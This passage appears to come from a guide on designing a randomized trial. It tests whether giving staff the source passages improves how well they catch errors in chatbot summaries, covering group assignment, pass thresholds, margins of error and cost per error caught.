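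She then picks 100 people at random to see the source passages for eight weeks, while the other 100 carry on as usual. If colleagues work closely together, she should assign whole teams, although this makes the results less precise. Afterwards, everyone takes a second test with new errors. Half the staff should take the two tests in the opposite order, in case one is harder. She should also hold back individual results until the end, because feedback alone could improve performance.

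The comparison group matters because people may do better on the second test just from knowing what to expect. Suppose that group catches 48% of the errors on the second test and wrongly changes 10% of the correct statements. The table shows three possible results for the group that saw the passages.

| Result | Errors caught | Right statements wrongly changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 63% | 11% | Give everyone the passages |
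| Failure | 51% | 10% | Return to the survey and try another change |
| Overcorrection | 63% | 25% | Keep the passages, but show staff which right statements they changed, then test again |

With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way for the difference in errors caught, and roughly three for the difference in correct statements changed. Both margins take into account that answers from the same person tend to be similar.

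The manager should set the pass mark before she sees any results. She might require that errors caught rise by at least ten points, and that correct statements changed rise by less than five, even at the top of that second figure's margin of error. The first result passes because its one-point rise in correct statements changed could be as high as four points, but not five. The second fails because its gain in errors caught is too small, and the third fails because it does not meet the limit on correct statements changed.

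She also needs to compare the benefit with the cost. If using the passages adds four minutes to each summary, that is 40 hours a day across the department, or $3,000 at $75 an hour. If 3% of the chatbot's statements are wrong, the 600 daily summaries contain 360 errors, and a gain of 15 points means that staff catch 54 more of them. Staff also wrongly change about 116 additional correct statements. If each wrong change wastes two minutes, each extra error caught costs about $61 in total. With overcorrection, it would cost about $136.

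The true cost per error is probably higher, because errors are much rarer in real work than in the test, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. The manager can check this by having an expert audit a random sample of finished summaries from both groups. If the change passes, she should repeat the test after six months, when the passages are no longer new and the chatbot may be making different mistakes.
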